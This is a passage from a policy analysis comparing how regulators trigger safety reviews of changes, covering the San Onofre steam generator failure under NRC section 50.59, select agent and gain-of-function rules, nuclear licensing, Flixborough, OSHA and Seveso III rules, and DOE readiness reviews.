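Edison's engineers screened the replacement and sent three changes in calculation methods on to full evaluation. They marked the first seven of the rule's eight criteria "N/A" and answered "no" to the eighth, which asks whether the operator has departed from a method in the safety report. The engineers therefore never evaluated the extra tubes, the new alloy or the new bars in writing against the criteria for physical changes.

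Two NRC branch chiefs who reviewed the package for the Inspector General thought parts of it were wrong. Edison had called the new materials "a vast improvement" without supporting the claim. It had also redone analyses to show that equipment would still perform its functions, and under the industry's guidance, a change that needs such reanalysis counts as adverse and must go to full evaluation. This may be the most important gap in the package, because the second criterion of a full evaluation asks whether equipment has become more likely to malfunction. But engineers relying on Mitsubishi's figures would probably have answered no.

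The error that drew the most attention was a change of computer program for calculating stresses in structures. The safety report described an analysis with ANSYS, but Edison used ABAQUS, another general-purpose program, for the new generators. Edison treated this as an adjustment to the existing method, which the rule allows if the results are essentially the same, and in test cases the two programs agreed to within 1 per cent. In NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), a follow-up inspection report, the inspectors concluded that Edison had switched to a different method. Edison could do that without an amendment only if the NRC had already approved ABAQUS for the intended application, and its evaluation did not address whether the NRC had done so.

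The inspectors nevertheless recorded only a minor violation, for inadequate paperwork, because they found that the NRC had approved ABAQUS elsewhere "in similar applications". The Inspector General pointed out that the rule requires approval for the "intended" application, and the inspector responsible conceded that his plan for checking this was "probably flawed". In a notice to operators, the NRC (2016) acknowledged that three of the supposed approvals were only research reports. The regional office relied instead on the licence for Comanche Peak, a Texas plant whose safety report described using ABAQUS to analyse burst pipes. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office was inclined to think that Edison had classified the switch correctly.

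Edison had also replaced a computer analysis of a burst steam line with manual calculations. The NRC explained in its 2016 notice that even adding two numbers can count as a method, so replacing a program with manual calculations may need approval too.

The largest omission was in a part of the safety report on mechanical systems. The Inspector General's staff compared that part with Edison's screening and found at least 14 changed methods of analysis that Edison had neither mentioned in the screening nor evaluated against the criteria. An experienced inspector who looked at the same part thought Edison should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of the 41 computer codes listed there.

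Screening alone might have been enough for some of the 14, but by 2014 the NRC could no longer tell. It did not know whether Edison had replaced some of the codes, or whether anyone had checked the replacements for this use. Section 50.59 requires no record of screened-out changes, so the missing entries did not prove that Edison had broken the rule. The NRC never inspected the matter because it came to light after the plant had closed.

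None of these errors caused the leak. The stress programs did not calculate the steam flow, and the model that did was outside the test because the eighth criterion covers only methods described in the final safety analysis report (FSAR). An NRC inspector who examined this in 2012 found that the FSAR did not describe how engineers had modelled the flow in the original generators. "If the methodology is not in the FSAR, they didn't depart from it," he told the Inspector General. Dapas and colleagues also found that the report lacked detail on the generators' design, partly because manufacturers treat such information as confidential.

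### What NRC inspectors checked

Every three years, an NRC team visits each plant to check a sample of the operator's decisions about changes. The visit to San Onofre in August and September 2009 came just before Edison began installing the Unit 2 generators. Three inspectors sampled 35 items: eight full evaluations, 15 changes that Edison had screened out and 12 permanent modifications. The steam generator package was one of the eight evaluations, and the team accepted all 35 items.

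The inspector assigned to the package spent two or three days on it. He had come to the NRC straight from college, and this was about his second such inspection. Another member of the team was still in training. The inspector said he usually searched the safety report for "steam generator" and read the passages that came up. The NRC's guide warns against relying on such searches, and he did not recall reading the part that listed the changed methods. He told the Inspector General that if he found such an omission now and the operator could not justify it, he would issue a violation immediately.

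The inspectors' report gave the package's number but not what they had examined in it, because the NRC does not record favourable findings in these routine reports. A later inspection of the Unit 2 installation relied partly on their conclusion. Neither later inspection at Unit 3 sampled that unit's package.

More time might have helped. The NRC allowed about 172 to 212 hours for the entire three-yearly inspection. A separate inspection of steam generator replacements had about 350 hours, but only about 60 were for design, including the 50.59 review. One of the branch chiefs said that reviewing Edison's package properly would take more hours than the programme allowed, and that many of those hours would go to getting the supporting documents.

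Inspectors missed the omissions again in 2012, after the leak. An NRC specialist checked that the changes Edison had evaluated appeared in the safety report, but he did not check whether the evaluation covered all the changes in the report.

The NRC's project managers, who oversee each plant's licence from headquarters, had another chance to notice. Their instructions require them to review each safety report update within 90 days and to consider changes made under section 50.59. The Inspector General checked 21 recent updates from various plants. Project managers had reviewed five on time, seven between 90 days and a year after receipt, and nine after more than a year. Only two of the 21 reviews referred to 50.59 changes. For San Onofre, the NRC could document reviews of just two of the six updates that Edison submitted between 2001 and 2011, and one of those reviews came after the leak.

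Two project managers called the work low-priority. One thought another headquarters group checked the 50.59 changes, and the other thought regional inspectors used the reports. A former head of the reactor office described the review as bookkeeping, but a more senior official considered it critical for knowing whether a plant still complied with its licence. NRC staff at San Onofre had noted that Edison's safety report omitted many changes made to the old generators over 25 years. Millstone had had the same problem. At San Onofre, it meant engineers were comparing the new generators with an incomplete account of the old ones.

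Dapas and colleagues responded with training for inspectors and clearer instructions for project managers. They did not increase the hours for inspecting 50.59 decisions, because that would have required taking time from other inspections or a larger budget. They argued that regions could already request extra hours for a complex change.

### Would an amendment review have found the flaw?

The NRC officials whom the Inspector General interviewed disagreed about this. The former deputy administrator of the regional office responsible for San Onofre said that, in hindsight, Edison should have applied for an amendment. He believed the replacement met the second criterion because poor flow conditions and weak tube supports had more than minimally increased the likelihood of a malfunction. He also called the design "fundamentally flawed" and said the NRC would not have approved it. But he was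 judging by what the agency knew in 2013, and he said he could not say what it had known in 2009 or 2010.

His former superior, the regional administrator, said a reviewer might have found the problem. San Onofre's design, he said, allowed steam to make up as much as 95 per cent of the steam-and-water mixture by volume (the void fraction), while no other plant in the industry exceeded 90 per cent. He said a reviewer would have noticed the outlier and asked about it. He thought it worth requiring an amendment for any major component of the reactor's cooling system.

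The next deputy administrator doubted that a review would have worked. He said that if an operator explains its model and reports the result, the NRC may accept the result, and its review will not find a mistake in the inputs or assumptions. The acting head of the reactor office also thought a review would have missed the problem.

The review by Dapas and colleagues contains evidence for both sides. The NRC's guidance on reviewing tube vibration was vague, and even in 2015 design tools did not fully cover vibration within the plane of the bend, so a reviewer in 2008 would have had little chance of predicting the failure. But the evidence also suggested that steam conditions in the new generators were outside the range in which other plants had operated successfully. A reviewer could have noticed that the design was unusual without finding the error in Mitsubishi's model. The regional administrator's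 argument is therefore more convincing, but it supports only the claim that the NRC would have asked the right question, and Edison might have answered with the same faulty calculations.

Dapas and colleagues proposed a similar check for future designs. Reviewers would first compare a steam generator with proven ones, and would examine its calculations in detail only if its design went substantially beyond theirs. The comparison was also meant for inspectors to use, even when an operator did not need an amendment.

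The environmental group Friends of the Earth petitioned the NRC in June 2012 to make Edison apply for an amendment. Its case was partly about motive. According to its comments in the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, the 2015 ruling on the petition, Edison's specification required the supplier to justify replacing the generators without prior approval. Fairewinds, a consultancy critical of the project, argued that the generators differed from the originals in too many ways to count as like-for-like. The NRC agreed that they were not identical, but Edison had never treated them as identical under the rule, and a replacement can differ from the original without needing an amendment.

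In a letter reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Edison ignored safety risks at San Onofre, Sen. Boxer says* (2013), two members of Congress, Barbara Boxer and Edward Markey, made the more serious charge that Edison and Mitsubishi had known of serious design problems before installation and had rejected safety improvements. Boxer and Markey quoted a Mitsubishi report that listed several difficulties with possible changes, including that they "could impede the ability to justify" the design without an amendment.

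Southern California Edison replied that it had never rejected a change to the void fraction because of section 50.59. It pointed out that Mitsubishi's design-stage analysis had found the steam conditions acceptable and no need to reduce the void fraction. These accounts can both be true. The faulty model made a fix look unnecessary, and the prospect of an amendment made it look burdensome, so the designers had little reason to press for one. An NRC investigation did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete information.

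The NRC rejected the petition in 2015. The plant had closed, so an order to amend its licences would have been pointless, and staff concluded that Edison had not needed an amendment for the new design. Staff had also decided that section 50.59 remained adequate for large components. They argued that the rule determines who must review a change, while separate quality assurance rules require the operator to verify that the design works. The NRC did cite Edison for failing to verify the design, and rated the Unit 3 violation as having low to moderate safety significance.

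NRC staff saw nothing wrong with designing a replacement to avoid an amendment, because a change that meets none of the eight criteria keeps the public adequately protected. That argument is sound if the operator has applied the criteria correctly, but whether Edison had done so at San Onofre was in dispute. A year before the petition decision, the acting head of the reactor office had told the Inspector General that he could not say whether Edison had needed an amendment, because so many methods were unaccounted for. The NRC did not investigate those gaps further before ruling in Edison's favour.

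### The record at other plants

The strongest evidence for the rule is its record elsewhere. The Inspector General found that, of the 65 American plants that use steam generators, 53 had replaced them under section 50.59 since 1989, and six had done so after a licence amendment. The former head of the reactor office said that those 53 replacements had caused the NRC no trouble. He added that a review of 12 years of 50.59 decisions had produced 138 findings, all of low safety significance.

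Given this record, San Onofre is weak evidence that operators generally choose unsafe generators when nobody reviews the design first. But the six replacements with amendments are too few to show much about whether amendments prevent failures. Two failed units among roughly 53 replacements is a failure rate of about 4 per cent. At that rate, if each replacement is independent, there is about an 80 per cent chance that all six would succeed even if the NRC's review made no difference.

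A working steam generator also does not prove that its operator applied the criteria correctly. Inspectors found the errors in San Onofre's evaluation only because the equipment failed for another reason. If the tubes had held, the package would have remained one of 35 items that the NRC had checked and accepted, and the 14 missing methods might still be unnoticed. The evaluations for the other replacements could contain similar mistakes even if those generators have not leaked.

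## New materials and activities as triggers in laboratories, fuel plants and chemical sites

At San Onofre, Edison's engineers had to judge whether new steam generators made a malfunction more likely, and NRC officials still disagreed about this after the plant had closed. Under many rules for dangerous materials, operators do not have to make that kind of judgement. They need a new review if they bring in a material that their permission does not list, hold more than a set quantity, or start a new type of work. The regulator does most of the thinking about risk beforehand, when it draws up the list or sets the quantity.

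### Select agents: organisms, amounts and types of work

The tularaemia laboratory described earlier would need an amendment for a new organism, a new room or a new line of work. According to an amendment guide from the CDC, the health agency that helps run the programme, a laboratory must have an approved "work objective" for an agent before acquiring it. A laboratory approved to test plague vaccines would therefore need an amendment before starting a different kind of plague research, even though the organism is already on its certificate.

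The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes "self-service" amendments, which a laboratory's responsible official enters online without needing approval. Adding a strain of an approved organism is one of them, although one strain can be much more dangerous than another, and the programme counts an organism that a laboratory has made drug-resistant as a separate strain. Because the regulations control experiments as well as strains, a laboratory still needs specific approval to select for drug resistance if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the resistance could make the disease harder to control.

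Toxins trigger registration when a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) holds more than a set amount. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* sets the limit at 500 milligrams for tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, and 1 milligram for botulinum toxin. The limits apply to each investigator, not to the building, so five investigators in one department could each hold 400 milligrams of tetrodotoxin, or 2,000 in total, without registering. Anyone transferring the toxin must still check who the recipient is and whether the need is legitimate.

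Regulators also have to update a list as new pathogens emerge. The SARS coronavirus caused an international outbreak in 2003, but laboratories holding it did not come under these rules until 2012. The law now requires a review of the list every two years (Federal Register, 2024). The regulations also cover some changes to organisms already on the list. For example, the government can exempt a weakened strain, but the exemption ends if anyone restores or increases the strain's ability to cause disease.

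A laboratory must renew its certificate every three years, and each year it must inspect every registered space and review its security plan. The responsible official must also review the procedures that kill an agent before material leaves containment. This review is required every year and whenever the principal investigator changes, the procedure changes or the procedure fails.

### Biosafety committees

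Most biological research involves no select agents. In the United States, universities and companies review much of this research themselves, through panels called institutional biosafety committees. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires the institutions it supports to have such a committee if they work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning genetic material joined together or made artificially.

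Under the current NIH Guidelines, a scientist whose experiment needs the committee's approval must also get approval before changing the experiment. For some lower-risk experiments, the scientist only has to notify the committee when the work begins. The committee must review the institution's research periodically, but the Guidelines set no interval for re-examining each project.

This trigger depends on a laboratory technique, which is an imperfect guide to danger. Under the Guidelines, a scientist who inserts a gene into a weakened virus may need the committee's approval, while a colleague who grows a more dangerous unmodified virus does not. Many institutions review both kinds of work anyway.

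In August 2026, NIH proposed to close this gap. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines and cover all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. The new policy would include toxins, prions and unmodified organisms that cause human disease, according to a table comparing the two sets of rules (NIH, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the Guidelines will apply until NIH adopts a final version.

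Institutions now report changes in the committee's membership to NIH every year. Under the draft, they would instead give NIH a written assurance that they will comply with the policy. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. Neither submission involves re-examining an experiment, so a committee would still depend largely on scientists to tell it when their projects change.

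### Gain-of-function research: replacing the list with a forecast

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. In 2012 the US government began special oversight of experiments that might have any of seven dangerous effects, but only if they involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins. The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists almost the same seven effects but covers any biological agent. These effects include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and changing the species it can infect.

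The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. This is work that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these effects. "Potential" gain-of-function research is work that could produce such a result. An agency may fund it only after a new independent body has reviewed it and made a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

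The scientist in charge makes the first judgement, before applying for money, and must attest to it in writing. The institution and the funding agency then check it. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists reported no such research.

The duty continues after the work starts. If an unflagged project begins to look like potential gain-of-function research, the scientist should halt it, analyse the risks with the institution's review panel and inform the agency. If it may be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. A project reviewed by the independent body should also stop if its "context" changes in a way that increases the risk, so a discovery in another laboratory could trigger a review even if the experiment itself had not changed. The institution must check reviewed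 projects at least once a year, whether or not anything has changed.

A list of organisms cannot provide this kind of trigger, because it covers only what a laboratory holds, not what an experiment turns out to do. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the provision for borderline cases because, he argues, no number of lists could cover everything the life sciences may produce.

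The drawback is a less certain rule, because the trigger depends on what experts expect. An experiment has the "potential" for an outcome if scientists in the field would generally expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", as opposed to thinking it possible but highly unlikely. ASPR (2026), the US health department's preparedness agency, still calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in a summary of the same name. Adapting a human virus to infect laboratory mice, for instance, changes the species it can infect, but the policy covers that work only if the adapted virus could do serious harm to society, and competent virologists might disagree about that. Scientists also have reasons to lean either way, since reporting a concern stops the work, while failing to recognise a dangerous result can mean losing up to five years of federal funding.

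The policy is taking effect in stages. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the White House released it on 28 July, although it is dated 20 July. Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to set up the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up review panels. The suspension of federally funded potential gain-of-function research that the president ordered in 2025 continues until the agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists.

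### Nuclear materials: limits in the licence

A licence to hold nuclear material normally specifies the material, the maximum amount the holder may possess and the permitted uses. The holder needs a licence amendment to go beyond any of these limits, however small the added risk.

Global Nuclear Fuel, which makes reactor fuel near Wilmington, North Carolina, was licensed to handle uranium containing up to 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In February 2023 the company announced that the NRC had approved an amendment raising the limit to 8 per cent. At a higher percentage, a smaller amount of uranium can start an accidental chain reaction, so a plant may need to change the size and spacing of its containers. Power Magazine's *In First, NRC Approves Nuclear Fuel Fabrication Enriched up to 8%* reports that the NRC had also approved a shipping container for the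 new fuel and new methods for analysing it. The plant, the shipping container and the methods each had their own baseline, so approval of one did not cover the others.

Radioactive materials below certain quantities do not require a specific licence. In October 2026 the NRC published a proposed rule that would replace its table of these quantities for many materials. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) explains that the new figures come from an existing table that determines when a container needs a warning label. The NRC considers them a better reflection of risk because they are based on dose limits and assumptions about exposure. Some sources that now require a licence amendment could become exempt. A quantity limit is easy to apply but may be hard to justify, and the amount that triggers a review can change even though the material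 is as hazardous as before.

### The change rule for fuel plants

A fuel plant can change in many ways without exceeding a limit in its licence. Section 70.72 of the NRC's regulations covers such changes to buildings, equipment, processes, computer programs and staff activities. Like the reactor rule, it leaves the first decision to the operator. eCFR's *Facility changes and change process* requires the operator to evaluate each change before making it. The evaluation covers the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new procedures or training, and who must authorise it. A temporary change must have an approved duration.

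The baseline is the plant's integrated safety analysis, a study of the accidents that could happen and the equipment or actions that would prevent them. The operator must obtain a licence amendment if the change would:

- create a new type of accident that could exceed the NRC's safety requirements if nothing prevented or limited it;
- use a process, technology or control system with which the operator has no experience;
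- remove a necessary safeguard without an equivalent replacement; or
- alter a safeguard that is the only thing preventing or limiting a serious accident.

A licence condition or another rule may also forbid the change, which is why Global Nuclear Fuel could not have used section 70.72 to move from 5 to 8 per cent.

These criteria require less estimation than those for reactors, since none depends on whether an increase in risk is more than minimal. Suppose a plant has a level sensor and a separate shut-off valve, either of which is enough to keep a tank from overfilling. The operator may replace the sensor with an equivalent one without approval. If the sensor were the only safeguard, the operator would need approval to alter it, even to improve it. The rule therefore triggers some unnecessary reviews, but the operator cannot avoid a review by arguing that the new sensor is better.

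For each change it makes without approval, the operator must keep a written evaluation until the licence ends. Each year it also sends the NRC a brief summary of changes to its safety records, along with any revised pages of the safety analysis summary. This annual report does not require anyone to review the whole plant again.

### The NRC's 2026 questions about change control

Operators cannot use section 70.72 to change the licence application or the supporting documents that the licence refers to. Some have obtained a licence condition that lets them do so. The NRC asked in *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, released on 18 June 2026, whether to offer this option to all operators covered by the same safety rules.

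The NRC is considering wording that would let an operator revise these documents without approval if the change did not make the design basis less effective, degrade safety, affect compliance with regulations or conflict with a licence condition. The operator would keep a record of its evaluation and send the NRC the revised chapters within 12 months. The existing special conditions require reports every six months. The NRC also asked what criteria it should use and whether it should specify what the operator's evaluation must contain.

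Read literally, "does not degrade safety" is stricter than the reactor rule, which permits minimal increases in risk. But the proposal does not define degradation, and the operator would decide whether it had occurred. The documents are also part of the baseline, so the operator could revise a commitment and then judge its next change against the revised version, long before the NRC saw the revision or the change.

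Elsewhere in the package, the NRC proposes to stop requiring reports on changes that operators and designers make to spent fuel storage casks under a similar rule. It argues that the records they must keep are sufficient. The San Onofre case partly supports this, since NRC staff had left many of Edison's reports unreviewed. But staff can still read an unreviewed report later, and it shows inspectors which records to request. In late October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* still described the materials package as a proposal.

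### Flixborough: a temporary pipe

On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England, and killed 28 people. The works made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one part of the plant, hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed under pressure through a row of six large reactors, each slightly lower than the last.

In late March, staff had found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. The reactor openings were 28 inches wide, but the available pipe was only 20 inches wide. Because the two reactors stood at different heights, the pipe needed a bend at each end of a sloping middle section. Staff attached it to the reactors with flexible metal bellows and supported it with scaffolding.

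The official court of inquiry, which reported in 1975, found that nobody had designed the pipe properly. The only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. Staff had calculated whether a straight pipe could carry the flow and withstand the pressure, but they had not accounted for the turning force that pressure produces in a bent pipe, which pushed the bellows out of line. Nobody had consulted the relevant British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide. Staff tested the assembly at a pressure below the level at which the plant's safety valves would open. The works engineer had left earlier in 1974 and the company had not replaced him, so nobody on site had the expertise to notice the problem.

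The pipe lasted about two months. The inquiry concluded that it then failed at a pressure somewhat higher than usual, releasing a huge cloud of cyclohexane that ignited. Some engineers argued that a smaller pipe had failed first, but the inquiry thought this unlikely. Whichever pipe failed first, the company had put an improvised pipe into a high-pressure system without a competent review.

A trigger based on materials or quantities would have missed this change. Cyclohexane was already the main substance in the process, and with one reactor removed the plant held slightly less of it. Flixborough shows that a plant can become far more dangerous without any new material arriving on site, though one accident is not enough to estimate how often unreviewed changes lead to disaster.

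### The American rule on management of change

In 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced a rule that would have covered the Flixborough pipe. The rule was part of a standard that OSHA (1992) issued to prevent or limit catastrophic releases of highly hazardous chemicals. The standard covers processes that involve listed chemicals at or above set quantities, such as 1,500 pounds for chlorine. Within a covered process, almost any change to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities triggers a review, known as management of change.

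The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule to protect people and the environment outside the plant. Its text, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, requires a company to consider five things before a change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. At Flixborough, such a rule would have required somebody to write down why the temporary pipe would hold and to set a time limit for its use.

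The company must authorise the change before making it, but neither agency has to approve it. This is the rule's main weakness, because filling in a form does not give a company expertise it lacks. Nypro's staff could have entered their straight-pipe calculation under "technical basis", and a manager who knew no more than they did could have signed it. The list of changes that trigger a review also does not mention staffing as such, although the works engineer's departure was probably one of the most important changes at Flixborough that year.

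The exception to the rule is a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". Without it, a plant would have to review every new bolt. But an incomplete specification can exempt a dangerous change. If the specification for a hose gives its width and pressure rating but not the material of its lining, a new hose could meet it and still dissolve in the chemical it carries, and the company would have no duty to review the change. The exception also depends on somebody checking the specification rather than just choosing a part that looks the same.

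The standard also requires a company to update its hazard analysis of each process at least every five years and to audit its compliance at least every three. OSHA explained in a 2006 letter that auditors should examine a representative number of past change reviews, so the company must keep enough of them to sample. It may discard much of the background material once it has incorporated the change into the next hazard analysis. An investigator of an accident six years later might therefore find the approval for a change but not the research behind it. A fuel plant, by contrast, must keep its evaluations until its licence ends.

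### The European Seveso rules

The European Union's rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town contaminated by a dioxin release in 1976. The current version, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, places sites in a lower or upper tier according to how much of certain dangerous substances they hold. The lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia.

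A company cannot avoid the rules by holding moderate amounts of several substances. For substances with the same kind of hazard, it divides the quantity of each, *q*, by the threshold for that substance, *Q*, and adds the results. The site is in the tier if

*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + … ≥ 1.

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both lower-tier thresholds, but the lower-tier rules apply because its fractions of the two thresholds add up to more than 1 (6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1). The American limits on toxins do not add up holdings across investigators in this way.

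Article 11 of the directive requires a review when a change to the installation, the process, or the nature, physical form or quantity of a dangerous substance could significantly affect major-accident hazards or move the site into another tier. Before making the change, the operator must review its safety documents, update them where necessary and inform the authorities of the details. The directive does not require the operator to wait for the authorities' consent, although national law may. Operators of upper-tier sites must also review their safety reports at least every five years.

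The Flixborough pipe would probably have triggered Article 11, but only if staff had recognised that it could cause a major accident. The American rule is safer on this point because it requires a review of any change that is not a replacement in kind, even if nobody suspects a danger.

### Simple triggers and broad ones

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Does work wait? | Fixed-interval duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
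| US select agent rules | Unlisted agent, room or type of work | Federal programme | Yes, for written approval, with exceptions such as new strains | Yearly internal inspection; renewal at least every three years |
| NIH Guidelines | New or modified work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids | Institution's biosafety committee | Yes, except for some lower-risk work | Periodic committee review; yearly membership update |
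| US gain-of-function policy | Possible dangerous effect | Scientist and institution first, then funding agency | Yes, and work under way must halt | Yearly check of reviewed projects |
| Nuclear material limits | Material, quantity or use beyond the licence | NRC | Yes | Licence renewal |
| Fuel plant change rule | Any change for evaluation; four criteria for an amendment | Operator first, NRC if a criterion is met | Yes, for the evaluation and any amendment | Yearly report to NRC |
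| US chemical rule | Any change except replacement in kind | Company | Yes, for the company's authorisation | Hazard analysis every five years; audit every three |
| Seveso III Directive | Significant modification or change of tier | Operator, which informs the authorities | Until it has updated its documents and informed them | Safety report review every five years for upper-tier sites |

Lists and limits are useful mainly because outsiders can check them. An inspector can compare the contents of a freezer with a certificate, or a uranium sample with a licence, without reconstructing anyone's reasoning. At San Onofre, by contrast, the inspector had to follow Edison's reasoning and missed changes that Edison had left out. A clear limit also protects people inside a company, because an engineer can point out that the licence stops at 5 per cent without having to win an argument about probabilities.

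A list covers only the hazards its writers foresaw, and a quantity limit gives people a reason to stay just below it. Training-compute thresholds for AI models have the same problem. Listing activities as well as materials helps when somebody finds a new use for an approved material, but only if the activities are described narrowly enough. If a certificate covered "plague research", a laboratory could replace a vaccine test with a much riskier experiment and remain within its terms.

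A broad duty to review every change avoids these gaps but leaves the judgement to the company that wants the change, as at San Onofre. A chemical safety inspector may learn of a change only years later, from an audit sample or an accident.

The fuel plant rule's criterion about unfamiliar technology is a useful compromise. The operator only has to establish whether it has used the technology before, which an inspector can check against the plant's history. Nobody has to list every risky technology in advance or calculate how much risk a new one adds. Inexperience is also a plausible warning sign, since people are more likely to overlook a hazard in equipment they have never run. But section 70.72 does not specify how much experience is enough, and an operator that had run one small trial of a new process might claim that it no longer needed approval to use it.

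## What happens after a trigger: holds, graded review and pre-approved changes

Once a trigger applies, somebody has to decide how much work stops, how thorough the new review should be and what the operator must show before proceeding. A regulator may hold only the proposed change or restrict the whole facility. It can also approve a class of changes before anyone makes them. When AI developers have stopped work, they have mostly done so voluntarily.

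### The path of a reactor licence amendment

When a change to an American reactor meets one of the eight criteria in section 50.59, the operator applies for a licence amendment. The reactor normally keeps running under its existing licence, but the operator cannot make the change until the amendment is approved. The operator describes the change, gives the technical case for it and sends a copy of the application to a designated state official. NRC staff question the operator and record their conclusions in a safety evaluation, like the one for the original licence but covering only the change. They may approve the change only if they have reasonable assurance that it will not endanger the public.

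The NRC must also decide whether the amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration", which determines whether it can take effect before a public hearing. Under section 50.92 of the regulations, the NRC can make this finding if the amendment would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already evaluated, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. The operator submits its own analysis of these points. The NRC then publishes a proposed finding, and the public normally has 30 days to comment.

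If the NRC makes the finding, it may issue the amendment immediately, even if someone has requested a hearing, and hold any hearing afterwards. Without the finding, it must complete any hearing it grants before issuing the amendment.

NRC's *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments* (1983) describes the "no significant hazards consideration" test as purely procedural. An amendment must meet the same safety standards whatever the finding. The test's threshold is higher than the one in section 50.59. A change that made an accident 15 per cent more frequent would exceed the industry's 10 per cent limit for a minimal increase, so the operator would need an amendment. But the NRC might well decide that 15 per cent is not "significant" and let the operator make the change before a hearing.

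This compromise came out of a long argument about delay. In 1957 Congress made hearings mandatory for reactor licences, and the regulator took this to include amendments, even if nobody objected. Congress stopped requiring hearings on uncontested amendments in 1962. The regulator could then skip advance notice for amendments without significant hazards, and it usually issued them first and announced them later. Critics charged that staff sometimes let their view of an amendment's merits influence whether they gave notice. In 1980 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC had to hold a requested hearing before an amendment took effect. The case, *Sholly v. NRC*, was about releasing radioactive gas from the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Congress then changed the law so that the hearing could come later, but it also required the NRC to write down its standards and to consult the public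 and the state.

### Faster hearings from December 2026

A new NRC rule sets firmer schedules for contested hearings. National Law Review (2026) reports that the NRC published the rule on 3 November 2026 and that it covers proceedings announced on or after 3 December. The rule creates three tracks. The "standard" track is for complex applications, such as a permit to build a commercial reactor. The "focused" track is for most licence amendments. The "expedited" track is for the narrowest cases, including some small increases in a reactor's permitted power.

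The Vanguard USA (2026) gives 18, 12 and six months as the limits for completing hearings on the three tracks, but National Law Review, which cites the rule page by page, treats 18 and 12 months as the usual schedules for reviewing the applications. It says the NRC expects standard and focused hearings to take about 11 to 13.5 months and expedited ones less than six. National Law Review's account fits better with the NRC's statement that most cases should finish in about a year. Hearings can continue past the completion date, but parts of the schedule then speed up, and anyone raising a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.

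The change in when hearings start may matter more. Hearings used to wait for NRC staff to finish their technical review. Now they will begin as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection for argument, which the agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, estimated could be within weeks. He said the hearing would never be the step that holds up a decision.

Shorter hearings give operators less reason to avoid an amendment, but only when the amendment is contested and raises significant hazards, since other amendments did not have to wait for a hearing. The faster schedule may disadvantage objectors, who will have to start arguing before they can read the staff's completed safety evaluation. The NRC has also stopped requiring its staff to compile a file of documents for the hearing.

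### Safety questions at Department of Energy sites

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns weapons plants, laboratories and waste sites, most of which the NRC does not license. Contractors run them, and DOE is both their customer and their safety regulator. DOE's nuclear safety rule, Part 830 of Title 10, still uses the term "unreviewed safety question", which the NRC dropped in 1999.

A contractor must apply the test before it changes the facility or procedures described in the safety analysis, or runs an experiment the analysis does not describe. The criteria are essentially those the NRC used before 1999, so on a strict reading even a slight increase in risk raises an unreviewed safety question. The contractor then needs DOE's approval.

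DOE's rule also has a trigger that applies even when no one has proposed a change. If an engineer finds a mistake in an old calculation of how much radioactive material a fire could release, for example, DOE calls this a potential inadequacy of the safety analysis. The contractor must put the facility in a safe condition and notify DOE, then determine whether the mistake raises an unreviewed safety question. It must send DOE an evaluation before lifting any operating restrictions.

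The contractor restricts work before completing the analysis because the engineer's discovery raises doubt about the plant as it is operating today. A reactor awaiting an amendment, by contrast, can keep running because the existing plant is still within its approved analysis and only the proposed change is in doubt.

### Checking that the plant is ready

DOE may approve the safety analysis for a major modification and still not let the facility start. Its Order 425.1D, issued in 2010, requires a readiness review before a new nuclear facility starts up or an existing one restarts after a substantial modification. In the most demanding type, the operational readiness review, the contractor's team examines the facility and then a DOE team does. Team members may not review their own work.

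The reviewers read procedures and training records, walk through the plant, interview operators, and watch them work and respond to simulated emergencies. For example, a safety analysis can assume that an operator will close a valve within five minutes of an alarm, but the reviewers may find during a drill that the operator cannot reach it in time. They separate the problems that the contractor must fix before start-up from those that can wait.

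The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, went through both rounds of readiness review after two accidents in February 2014. A truck caught fire underground, and nine days later a drum of waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst and released radioactive material. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with a wheat-based cat litter as an absorbent instead of a clay one, a substitution that must have looked trivial, and the litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. The repository revised its safety analysis and changed its ventilation. After the contractor and DOE completed their readiness reviews in 2016, it resumed placing waste underground in January 2017.

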